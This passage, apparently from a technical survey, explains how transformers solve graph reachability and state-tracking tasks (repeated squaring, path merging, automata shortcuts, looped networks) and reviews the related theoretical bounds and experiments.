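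The construction keeps a record for every pair of vertices. Let Bₗ(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2ˡ edges leads from i to j. At the start, B₀(i, j) is true if i and j are the same vertex or an edge leads from i to j. Each loop then applies

Bₗ₊₁(i, j) = true if, for some vertex k, both Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j) are true

The first layer of the block checks every combination of i, k and j separately, and the second checks, for each pair i and j, whether any k succeeded. Two paths of up to four edges join into one of up to eight, so the distance covered doubles with each loop. For the chain:

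| Loops completed | Longest path covered | Vertices recorded as reachable from vertex 1 | Breadth-first steps needed for the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 edge | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 edges | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 edges | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 1 to 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 edges | all ten | 9 |

The network is better described as running repeated squaring, at exactly one step per loop, than as running breadth-first search and skipping some of the steps. To extend vertex 1's reach from four edges to eight, the network must already have stored what vertex 5 can reach, and a breadth-first search from vertex 1 keeps no such information. The record for vertex 1 could suggest breadth-first search if read alone.

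The theorem also gives a guarantee for ordinary transformers, whose depth is fixed. Unrolling the loops yields 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Rounding up adds less than 1 to log₂ n, so d layers are enough if 20 + 2 log₂ n ≤ d, which means

n ≤ 2^((d − 20)/2)

For d = 40 this is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 vertices (2,048 with the exact layer count). A 40-layer network that advanced one edge per layer could follow paths of at most 40 edges.

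In this construction, memory becomes a problem well before depth does, because the input is so long. The graph takes n² tokens, one for each entry of its adjacency matrix, and the network needs another n³ blank padding tokens so that each combination of i, k and j has its own position. For 1,024 vertices, that makes about 1.07 billion padding tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal say that 80 layers make the size limit practically unbounded, at 2.1 billion vertices, but a graph that large would need about 10²⁸ padding tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a large context window, and a graph with only 64 vertices already needs 262,144 padding tokens.

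The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to tell whether two vertices lie on one cycle of 2n vertices or on two separate cycles of n. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training iterations once n reached 7. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so a model cannot improve its predictions during training by examining only a few of them. Abbe and colleagues argue that this makes the task hard to learn.

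### Trading depth for width

Making a fixed-depth transformer wider, by giving each token a longer vector or by adding padding tokens, does not help with connectivity in Merrill and Sabharwal's model. Even if the width grows as a power of n, the transformer stays inside TC⁰, as long as a program with logarithmic memory can compute its weights.

Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that two layers can distinguish one cycle of n vertices from two cycles of n/2 if the width, meaning the number of entries in each token's vector, is proportional to n. A slightly greater width is enough to determine connectivity in general graphs with high probability. The two results are compatible because Yehudai and colleagues let the feed-forward part of a layer compute any function of a token's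 vector. Attention collects the whole cycle, or a compressed version of the graph, in a single token, and the feed-forward part solves the problem there. The analysis therefore counts all the steps of the search as part of a single layer, whereas the feed-forward part of a standard transformer layer has only one hidden layer.

Yehudai and colleagues also have a construction that spreads the steps over the layers. Each vertex has one token, which starts as that vertex's row of the adjacency matrix A. A number of layers proportional to L turns it into the corresponding row of Aᴸ. Each entry of Aᴸ counts the walks of exactly L edges between two vertices. This is close to a breadth-first search from all vertices at once, with each multiplication by A extending the walks by one edge.

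If the width grows more slowly than n, depth matters again. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same generous feed-forward parts but narrower vectors. Its input size N is the total number of vertices and edges. For undirected connectivity, a depth proportional to log N is enough with a width of N^ε, for any ε > 0. The paper also proves that the depth cannot grow more slowly at this width, assuming that distributed computers with limited memory need about log n rounds of communication to tell one cycle from two. For directed reachability and shortest paths, its constructions have the same depth but need a width of N^(1/2 + ε). The paper leaves open whether blank tokens could replace the extra width. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does this for directed reachability, using n³ blank tokens.

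A little extra depth does not always make up for missing width. Yehudai and colleagues study the task of finding two vertices with edges in both directions between them, where each token again starts as a row of the adjacency matrix. They prove, without relying on any conjecture, that the product of width, precision, number of heads and depth must grow at least in proportion to n. Halving the width of such a network can therefore mean doubling its depth. The bound depends on that input format, in which a token's vector may be too short to hold its whole row.

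### Searches that seem to need one step after another

Repeated squaring works because the two halves of a path can be found independently. The network can compute which vertices are reachable from vertex 5 before it computes whether vertex 5 is reachable from vertex 1. Many other searches lack this property, including some that look very similar.

Suppose we replace edges with rules such as "if A and B hold, then C holds", and ask which facts follow from a given set. As in breadth-first search, each step adds every fact whose conditions have all been met. But what follows from A depends on which other facts hold, so there is no single answer to compute in advance. Horn satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of such rules is consistent, is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve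 in time proportional to a power of log n. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too, and NC would equal P. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that unless NC = P, transformers cannot solve P-complete problems even if their depth grows as a power of log n.

Ordered depth-first search is also in this group. It tries the neighbours of each vertex in a prescribed sequence, and the problem is to decide which of two vertices it visits first. John Reif proved in 1985 that this problem is P-complete. Intuitively, the second half of the run depends on which vertices the first half visited, and there are far too many possible sets of visited vertices to prepare a continuation for each. If the order does not matter and the only question is which vertices the search eventually reaches, the problem is ordinary reachability, and logarithmic depth is enough. Whether a network can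 compress a search into few layers therefore depends on how much of the search's behaviour the mapping has to reproduce.

A language model can perform more sequential steps by generating tokens before it answers. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a model of fixed depth can perform step t while it generates token t. The TC⁰ proof does not cover this case because it applies only to models that never read their own output. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found such a mapping in two-layer transformers trained to write out intermediate results, for example while determining whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The first layer locates the end of the input, the second fetches the t-th bit, and the feed-forward network combines it with the previous state. How much this adds depends on the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal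 show that a number proportional to log n leaves the transformer inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that polynomially many are enough for every problem in P, which includes ordered depth-first search. For that search, the tokens generated so far can also serve as the list of visited vertices. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that raising any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens to r(n)^(1+ε) makes additional problems solvable, however small ε is.

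### If every input is finite, does the limit matter?

For graphs up to any given size, some fixed depth is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their negative results apply to sufficiently large inputs, and that a transformer may solve small ones easily. With unlimited width, even a very shallow network could store the answer for every possible graph, but this quickly becomes impractical, since there are 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) undirected graphs on ten labelled vertices and 2¹⁹⁰ on twenty. The practical question is how quickly the necessary resources grow, which the theorems help answer. Going from 1,000 vertices to a million requires about 20 extra layers with repeated squaring, but up to 999,000 with one edge per layer.

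Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) tested such growth rates by training transformers of 6 to 24 layers to track the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five objects. In this task, too, each state depends on the one before, and logarithmic depth is sufficient. They recorded the longest sequence on which the best model of each size was at least 95% accurate. That length doubled with about every 4.8 additional layers, while doubling the width of six-layer models added only about seven positions. For this task, then, the theoretical limits did predict how long a sequence trained networks of a given depth could handle.

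The objection is stronger when the goal is to explain how one particular network handles small graphs. If a transformer with 40 layers correctly reports a path across the ten-vertex chain, it could have advanced one edge per layer, doubled the distance every two layers, or matched the graph to a stored pattern. Forty layers are enough for any of these, so the theorems don't determine which one the network learned.

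## Several search steps in one layer

Attention can combine results the network has already computed for different vertices, so one layer can extend a search by several edges. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues explain why two layers are enough for the ten-vertex chain, using a simplified transformer that reads undirected graphs.

### From A to A⁹ in two layers

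The network has one token per vertex. The token for vertex i starts with row i of the identity matrix I, which identifies the vertex, and row i of the adjacency matrix A, which lists its neighbours. Every vertex counts as its own neighbour, so A has ones on its diagonal. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ is then positive exactly when j is at most k edges from i.

Stacking the tokens as rows gives h₀ = [I, A]. Each layer computes

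Attn(h) = (1/n) ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

where n is the number of vertices, W holds the layer's weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then appends the result to h. An ordinary transformer would add it to the residual stream, and would also have a softmax and a feed-forward network.

Suppose W is the identity matrix. Because the graph is undirected, A equals its own transpose, so h₀h₀ᵀ = I + A². Multiplying by h₀ gives

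(I + A²)[I, A] = [I + A², A + A³]

No entry is negative, so ReLU has no effect, and dividing by n does not change which entries are positive. After one layer the network therefore holds

h₁ = [I, A, (I + A²)/n, (A + A³)/n]

The highest power of A has risen from 1 to 3. In general, if the highest power before a layer is m, then hhᵀ contains A²ᵐ, and multiplying by h gives A³ᵐ. The second layer therefore reaches A⁹. The network's output is the sum of all the blocks, and its entry for vertices 1 and 10 is positive because they are nine edges apart.

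The chain also shows where the factor of three comes from. Before the first layer, the token for vertex 1 lists {1, 2} and the token for vertex 3 lists {2, 3, 4}. The lists share vertex 2, so the attention weight between the two tokens is positive, and the layer adds vertex 3's list to vertex 1's, giving {1, 2, 3, 4}. In the second layer, vertex 1's new list shares vertex 4 with vertex 7's list, {4, …, 10}, so the layer combines them into the whole chain, {1, …, 10}. This matching relies on undirected edges. In a directed graph, vertices 1 and 3 could both have an edge to vertex 2 without any path from 1 to 3.

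With suitable weights, a network with L layers gives correct answers on every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ, where the diameter is the length of the longest shortest path within any connected part of the graph. Ye and colleagues call 3ᴸ the network's capacity and prove a matching upper bound for nonnegative weights. If the number of vertices n is at least (7/3) · 3ᴸ + 2, then for any such weights the network fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. For example, a two-layer network fails on some graph of diameter 10 when n is at least 23.

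The proof has two cases. In the first, some layer links two vertices from separate parts of some graph. This error depends on a limited number of vertices, so the others can form a path of 3ᴸ + 1 edges without removing it. Negative weights would break this argument, because a new contribution could cancel the error. In the second case, no layer makes such an error. Information then spreads at most three times as far with each layer, so the network misses the connection between the ends of the path.

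Training did not enforce nonnegative weights, but the limit held anyway. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs of vertices up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

### A list for every vertex

As with repeated squaring, merging requires information about other vertices that a breadth-first search from vertex 1 never stores. The lists at vertex 1's token don't show this difference, since they match breadth-first search after one, three and nine steps, but an intervention would. To connect vertex 1 to vertex 10 in the second layer, the network needs a vertex whose list contains 10 and shares a member with {1, 2, 3, 4}, and only vertex 7 has such a list. Suppose we overwrite what the first layer added to vertex 7's token with the values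 from a graph in which vertex 7 has no edges, and leave the original edges in place. A breadth-first search would still find the path, because its state is still {1, 2, 3, 4} and the edges are unchanged, but the network would output that there is no path.

The algorithm that fits stores a list for every vertex. Each layer performs one step, which triples the range of all the lists. This takes more storage than breadth-first search. In the simplified transformer, each token grows from 2n numbers to 8n after two layers, or from 20 to 80 for the chain.

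### Path merging in a trained transformer

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues found a similar algorithm in a transformer trained only on final answers (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2025). Each prompt lists the edges of a directed graph without cycles, then a start and a goal, and the network has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. The network has six layers with one attention head each and a hidden dimension of 16. Every token can attend to every other token.

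Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of an example by its lookahead, which is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. Random graphs seldom need a lookahead above two, so they built balanced training graphs in which all lookaheads are equally common and there are no useful heuristics. After training on 883 million balanced examples with up to 41 vertices, the network was at least 96% accurate at every lookahead from 1 to 20. A network trained on random graphs was 93% accurate at lookahead 4 but only 26% accurate at lookahead 5.

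To find out how the network solves a particular example, Saparov and colleagues reconstruct its computation graph, a record of which tokens pass information to which others in each layer. Starting from the last layer, they set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value and keep those that affect the answer. In the earlier layers, they also keep weights that affect the attention weights selected in the last layer. They then alter the input, for instance by replacing a vertex with one that is not in the input graph, to determine which vertices each selected weight depends on. Finally, they discard every operation that they cannot trace from the input to the output.

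In path merging, the algorithm they were looking for, each vertex's token stores a set of vertices reachable from it. A layer copies one vertex's set into the token of another vertex that can reach it, and that token then holds the union of the two sets. The network may also work backwards and store the vertices from which each vertex can be reached. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges led from every vertex on the path to the final token in the last layer. Path merging explained 92% to 99% of examples, depending on the lookahead, compared with 0% to 5% in an untrained network.

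The network trained on random graphs is a harder comparison than an untrained network, which has no algorithm to find. At lookahead 5, this network was 26% accurate, yet the method found path merging in 88 of 100 randomly sampled examples. Most of those examples must have combined path merging with a wrong answer. A high score therefore shows that information moved between tokens as expected, but not that this movement determined the answer. Saparov and colleagues did not test the stored sets with interchange interventions, and they acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples.

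Their finding about scale applies to small models trained from scratch. Training almost never succeeded on the largest graphs for models with eight layers and a hidden dimension of 16. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters showed no clear relation between size and the number of examples needed to learn the task. Saparov and colleagues take this as a sign that scale alone will not produce robust search, but they say that much larger models might learn it. The effect of scale may also depend on the type of graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that larger models learn connectivity more easily on grids than on disconnected chains. Its models learn the edges during training instead of reading them in the prompt.

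### Why the number of steps per layer varies

If every merge used the largest sets available, the distance covered could double in each layer. For example, if vertex 1's token holds {1, …, 5}, merging in {5, …, 9} adds four vertices, but merging in {5, 6} adds only one. In the network trained on balanced graphs, only 69% to 86% of merges used the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues point out that larger merges are unnecessary because the network has more layers than its longest searches require. Limited training can then reduce accuracy on longer searches. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but its accuracy fell to 67% at 16 and about 50% from 17 on.

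The number of search steps a layer covers can thus differ between inputs, so a fixed mapping, such as one that always assigns s₃ to layer 2, will fail on some inputs. A better description of the algorithm does not specify which sets a layer merges. It requires only that each set contains nothing unreachable and that the sets grow fast enough to determine the answer by the last layer.

The order of the edges in the prompt can affect how many search steps fit in one layer. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks*) analyse transformers whose tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, as in most language models. The prompt gives the edges as pairs, such as (1, 2) and (2, 3), and a starting point. The answer is the vertex a given number of steps further along the chain. Tian, Chen and colleagues assume that the first layer joins the two members of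 each pair and that in every later layer a token gathers information from earlier tokens with which it shares a vertex. If the pairs appear in the order of the chain, the information at a token doubles with each layer. In a more favourable order it triples, because a token can extend its stretch of the chain at both ends at once.

Under these rules, a network with L layers can follow between 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 and (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2 steps, depending on the order in which the prompt lists the edges. For four layers the range is 7 to 13, so a four-layer network can cross the ten-vertex chain, which takes nine steps, for some edge orders but not others.

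For three layers, the bounds are 3 and 4. A trained three-layer model answered 99.6% of three-step questions correctly when its vectors had at least 512 entries, but only 11.9% when they had 128. This fits the assumption that each token must store several vertices at once. Accuracy was 46.1% on four-step questions and 25.1% on five-step questions. When the pairs came in a suitable order, the model answered four-step questions accurately, but not five-step ones.

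Ma and Sojoudi's transformer writes out a depth-first search, one vertex per move, and also compresses search steps within its layers. Two layers are enough to choose an unvisited neighbour. A single layer can do this on dense graphs only if the product of its number of heads, width and precision grows with the square of the number of vertices. With k ≥ 3 layers, the network can also look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ edges ahead to check which neighbours lead to the target. This helps it avoid wrong branches, although Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that it shortens the search in the worst case.

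The number of edges or steps that these networks cover in a single forward pass differs widely:

| Layers | Ye and colleagues: undirected graph, one adjacency row per token | Tian and colleagues: list of pairs, attention to earlier tokens only | Ma and Sojoudi: look-ahead in a directed graph given as a list of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 27 | 3 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 81 | 7 to 13 | 3 |
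| 5 | 243 | 15 to 40 | 5 |
| 6 | 729 | 31 to 121 | 9 |

Part of the difference comes from the input format. An adjacency row supplies all of a vertex's neighbours before the first layer, while a network that reads a list of edges must first collect them. The last column describes only one construction, so a network with other weights might look further ahead.

### Training graphs that exceed the capacity

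A network with enough layers to run an algorithm may still learn something else. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices and an edge probability of 0.08. The models classified every pair of vertices correctly on almost all new random graphs, but on almost no graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains. The longest path in the chain graphs has nine edges, which is within the capacity of two layers. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings did not help.

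Their explanation assumes a symmetry in which renaming a graph's vertices only renames the network's output. Then, for the simplified transformer with nonnegative weights, every n × n block of a layer's weight matrix must be a combination of the identity matrix I and the all-ones matrix J. The I part compares two vertices' lists entry by entry, which produces the powers of A. The J part multiplies the sums of the two lists. For the original adjacency rows, these sums are the vertices' degrees, or numbers of edges. A network that relies on J treats two vertices as connected if both have many edges, wherever those edges lead. This heuristic often works on random graphs. It fails on two separate cliques, groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other, because all the degrees are high but no path joins the groups.

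Training on graphs beyond the capacity strengthens the heuristic, the J part. If two vertices are connected but more than 3ᴸ edges apart, the I part adds nothing to their score, however large its weights are, while the J part raises it. Training on disconnected graphs weakens the J part, because there it predicts connections that do not exist. For symmetric, nonnegative weights and a simplified loss function, Ye and colleagues prove conditions under which the second effect outweighs the first and the J part disappears.

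The remedy is to remove graphs that are too deep for the network from the training data. In a one-layer network with a capacity of 3, training only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3 moved almost all the weight into the I part. With a limit of 2, the network failed on longer paths, and with a limit of 4, it had trouble learning the algorithm at all. Including a small share of graphs beyond the capacity did no harm. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9 succeeded on the pairs of ten-vertex chains and improved on the cliques. The simplified network's weights show that it learned matrix powering, whereas for the ordinary transformer the evidence is its accuracy on unfamiliar graphs.

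Saparov and colleagues' network also failed on long searches, but in its case because too few of its random training graphs required them. Both results suggest that the training data should include searches close to the network's limit but few beyond it.

### Shortcuts for any process with few states

Connectivity is a special case of a more general kind of compression. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study semiautomata, which have a finite set of states Q and a rule for updating the state after each input symbol:

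qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

A transformer could process T symbols by performing one update in each of T layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T, and they prove that every semiautomaton has one with depth proportional to log T.

The method combines the updates before applying them to a state. Consider a corridor of four squares in which a walker moves left or right and stays put when a wall blocks the way. The instruction "right" sends squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 2, 3, 4 and 4. Performing it twice sends them to 3, 4, 4 and 4. A network can work this out without knowing where the walker is, and it can combine the third and fourth instructions at the same time. If it keeps combining the results in pairs, after about log₂ T rounds it has one table for the whole sequence of T instructions, which gives the final square for any starting square. In Liu and colleagues'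 construction, the vectors grow in proportion to the number of states, and the feed-forward part grows in proportion to the square of that number.

Path merging also prepares an answer for every starting point. A graph with N vertices has 2ᴺ possible reached sets, but breadth-first search needs only one list per vertex, because the set reached from two vertices together is the union of the sets reached from each. Ordered depth-first search has no comparable property.

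Some processes need even fewer layers. A single layer can determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones by averaging over all the symbols and using its feed-forward part to work out whether the count is odd. Two layers are enough for corridors of any length, because the network can identify when the walker last touched a wall and count the moves since then. More generally, a fixed depth is enough for every solvable semiautomaton, roughly one that can be built from counters and simple memory units. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is not solvable in this sense, so the depth must grow with T unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, and most theorists think NC¹ is larger.

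Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every semiautomaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy at some depth, although training was unstable. In the corridor task, some attention heads identified the moments when the walker touched a wall, as the two-layer construction requires. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the networks fully implement the constructions.

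The learned shortcuts were fragile. Transformers trained to detect an odd number of ones lost accuracy when the proportion of ones changed, and did worst on counts that were rare in training. A step-by-step solution has no difficulty with large counts because it stores only whether the count so far is odd. The shortcut appears to depend on the count itself, which is not a state of the step-by-step process, so a mapping to that process has no variable for the quantity that the network's errors depend on. Transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out the intermediate states did not have this weakness.

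### Which shortcuts do models learn?

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 successive rearrangements. They compared the models with several candidate algorithms using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal vectors. If a model performed one rearrangement per layer, a probe at layer 4 could recover the correct order for about the first 4 positions in the sequence. If it combined rearrangements in pairs, the probe could recover the order for about the first 16 positions, and this number would double with each further layer.

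The models showed roughly this doubling. In some of them, probes could detect early on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, while the rest of the answer emerged by doubling. Activation patching separated the models into the same two groups. Li and colleagues found no evidence of one step per layer, and no complete constant-depth solution even for three objects, where one exists. They caution that these patterns are necessary for the corresponding algorithm but do not prove that a model uses it.

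A model's architecture and initial weights affected which of the two methods it learned more than its size did. Pythia models usually learned plain pairwise combination if they had already been trained on text, and usually computed the odd-or-even property first if they had not. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. In some cases, two runs that differed only in the order of the training data learned different methods. The mapping found in one trained model may therefore not apply to another with the same architecture and task. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open the question of when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or pairwise composition.

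Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained transformers to write down every intermediate state of a semiautomaton, then gradually removed those states from the training data. Four-layer models could learn to do without the written states on tasks of 15 to 25 steps. For a given number of parameters, wider models succeeded more consistently than deeper ones, which would be surprising if each layer took over one written step. Accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as the models wrote out fewer steps.

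Depth still limits this compression. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers had to multiply a sequence of elements of a finite group without writing out intermediate products. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed, even when training supplied the correct product at every position. The length at which accuracy collapsed increased with the number of layers.

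## How many steps a looped network takes per loop

Sharing weights across loops does not determine how many steps a network takes per loop. A network that works through n steps in order over T loops must average at least n/T steps per loop. It could also take more steps per loop and do nothing in the remaining loops. Or it could combine steps in parallel instead of working through them in order, as transformers with separate weights for each layer do. Zhang and colleagues trained about 170 small looped transformers to find out which of these happens.

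### Tasks with a known answer at every position

Each input is a sequence g₁, …, gₙ. At every position i, the network has to output the prefix product

pᵢ = g₁ ∘ g₂ ∘ … ∘ gᵢ

which is the result of carrying out the first i operations in order. In the simplest task, parity, each element is 0 or 1 and pᵢ is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. Other tasks use operations from a group, a set in which any two operations performed in succession amount to another operation in the set. S₄ consists of the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and S₅ of the 120 rearrangements of five. A₅ contains the 60 of those 120 that take an even number of swaps.

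These tasks are serial computations with the update rule pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ ∘ gᵢ. They are not searches, because the network has no goal to find and no alternatives to explore. They are well suited to measuring how many steps a network takes per loop because researchers know every intermediate value and the network has to output each one at its own position. Researchers can apply the output layer after every loop to see which positions the network has answered so far.

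The repeated block had two or four layers, and the training sequences grew in stages to at most 32 elements. Except where noted below, the training loss depended only on the outputs after the last loop, so there were no targets for intermediate loops such as loop 3 or loop 10.

### Convergence time

For a sequence of length n, the convergence time of position i is the first loop from which the decoded answer at that position no longer changes:

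τ(n, i) = min { k : ŷᵢ(t) = ŷᵢ(T) for all t ≥ k }

Here ŷᵢ(t) is the output layer's answer at position i after loop t, and T is the last loop. The largest value over all positions, τₘₐₓ(n), is the loop at which the whole sequence has settled. Zhang and colleagues compute it only on inputs the network solves, so mistakes do not distort the timing.

What matters is how τₘₐₓ grows with n. If it stays flat, longer inputs need no extra loops, and the network is using a shortcut or refining all its answers together. Logarithmic growth indicates that it combines elements in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Linear growth indicates serial work. The idealized values are:

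| Length n | Shortcut taking 3 loops | Combining in pairs | Serial, two positions per loop | Serial, one position per loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 32 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 32 |

At length 8 the first three methods are almost indistinguishable, so a researcher needs measurements at several lengths.

Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on parity networks that received one element per loop and so could not finish early. Convergence time grew by 1.00 loop per added element, as expected. The check is weaker for the contrast case, parity networks with a fixed number of loops, which gave slopes of about 0.4 rather than zero over the narrow range of lengths they could solve. Convergence time also measures when the decoded answer settles, which may be later than when the network computed it, although damage experiments support the serial interpretation.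 Measures that compare successive loops are less useful here because they mostly describe loops after the network has settled.

### Speed follows the number of training loops

Every network that learned the S₄ or A₅ task worked from left to right. The solved prefix, the run of correct answers from the start of the sequence, grew by a nearly constant number of positions per loop at every length tested. This speed, v, was close to the training length divided by the number of training loops:

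v ≈ n_train / T_train

Over 23 networks, with ratios spanning a factor of eight, the speed grew as the ratio raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. An exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality. The results for S₄ were:

| Loops for a training sequence of length n | Positions per loop needed to finish | Networks | Median speed (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 4 | 0.51 (0.51–0.52) |
| n | 1 | 2 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) |
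| n/2 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 (1.93–2.13) |
| n/4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 (3.60–4.00) |
| log₂ n + 3, small network | varies with n | 16 | 2.00 (1.86–2.42) |
| log₂ n + 3, medium network | varies with n | 4 | 1.88 (1.86–1.88) |
| log₂ n + 3, large network | varies with n | 4 | 2.73 (2.09–3.33) |

The networks were fast enough because training penalizes a serial network that is too slow to get the last positions right. More surprisingly, they were no faster than necessary. With two loops per position, a network could finish halfway through and idle, but these networks spread the work over all the loops. Zhang and colleagues call this an empirical regularity. They have not shown that faster solutions exist that would have been equally easy to learn, so it is unclear whether training avoids fast solutions or just finds slow ones more easily.

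The rule determines where a mapping can place the states. With 2n loops, p₅ settles at about loop 10, and with n loops it settles at loop 5. With n/4 loops, the network completes four positions per loop, so p₅, p₆, p₇ and p₈ all settle in loop 2. We can't tell from the speed whether the layers inside the block compute these four in order or all at once.

The logarithmic schedule gave a network five loops for four elements and eight loops for 32, apart from small random variations. Combining 32 elements in pairs takes five rounds, so eight loops leave some room for this parallel method. The networks did not switch to it. They still advanced linearly, at about two positions per loop, which settles only about 16 of 32 positions in eight loops, so they fell short on the longest sequences. Even small networks had no difficulty with a constant ratio of four positions per loop, which suggests that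 the mixture of ratios held the speed down.

The rule has limits that depend on the task. Parity networks never went slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops they had. The proposed reason is that attention can combine several bits as easily as one, so a slower network would be no simpler. Networks for A₅ instead had an upper limit on speed. At ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2, they processed 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90 positions per loop, but at a ratio of 4 they processed only about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the operation itself, since a network for A₅ has to learn the results for 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs, compared with 576 for S₄.

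Learning times support this explanation. Small networks needed about 500 training steps to learn how to combine two elements of S₄ and about 4,000 for A₅. Even 40,000 steps were not enough for S₅, which has 14,400 pairs. Training medium-sized networks for longer on pairs alone in the first stage solved the problem, and all ten runs then learned to handle long S₅ sequences. Circuit complexity would not have predicted the difference between A₅ and S₅, because the two tasks are equally hard by that measure.

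### Does sharing weights cause the serial method?

Transformers with untied weights handle similar tasks differently. Those studied by Li and colleagues combined rearrangements in pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight tying leads training to produce the serial method instead of the parallel one.

Looped networks may work serially because the pairwise construction by Liu and colleagues needs a different distance at each step. Layer l combines the result at position t with the result 2^(l−1) positions earlier, so the distance is one position in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third. Separate layers can each store their own distance, but a shared block would have to compute the next distance from its current state. A serial method can apply the same rule in every loop. Zhang and colleagues gave some looped networks learned position vectors, which could have helped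 them find the right distance, but these networks also worked serially.

The comparison between studies has a weakness, however. The transformers of Liu and colleagues had far fewer layers than symbols to process, so one step per layer could not have worked, while many of the looped networks had a loop for every position. The networks with the logarithmic schedule are the fairer comparison because they also had fewer loops than positions.

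Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the layers shared weights. Every network applied 12 layers but cycled through 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 distinct sets of weights. In one version, all networks had the same width, so those with more distinct layers had up to ten times as many weights. In the other, networks with more distinct layers were narrower, which kept the number of weights equal. The table shows the average proportion of correct positions on sequences of 64 elements, twice the longest training length.

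| Distinct sets of weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, same width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| S₄, same number of weights | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A₅, same width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| A₅, same number of weights | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With equal numbers of weights, the fully untied network did worst on S₄, and no network with three or more distinct layers learned A₅. At equal width, though, the fully untied network did better than the fully tied one on both tasks, and networks with two distinct layers did better than those with one in every row. The experiment therefore shows that some sharing helps when the number of weights is limited. The scores provide little evidence about which method each network used, because they measure accuracy and not convergence time.

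### A walk around a cycle

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of both kinds of network on a task closer to graph search. The prompt lists the edges of a directed 16-vertex cycle in shuffled order, and the network has to name the vertex that is a given number of edges (1 to 15) past a starting vertex. It does not have to report the vertices in between. One network applied a block of four layers eight times, and the other had 32 separate layers and eight times as many weights.

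All five runs of the looped network learned the task at the learning rate used for most experiments, while none of the untied runs did. Four of the five untied runs succeeded at about a third of that rate, so the untied network could represent a solution but learned it under a narrower range of settings.

Sesodia and colleagues then trained probes to read the intermediate vertices from the token just before the answer. For a walk of four edges in the looped network, the successive vertices became readable at layers 8, 11, 15 and 16. In an untied network that had learned the task, none was readable before layer 26, and then all four became readable within five layers. The untied network could have used its earlier layers to join edges at other tokens, as in path merging, which these probes would not detect.

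The pace depended on the number of loops here too. The networks in this comparison all applied 32 layers in total, and the walks had eight edges:

| Block | Loops | Progress along the walk |
|---|---|---|
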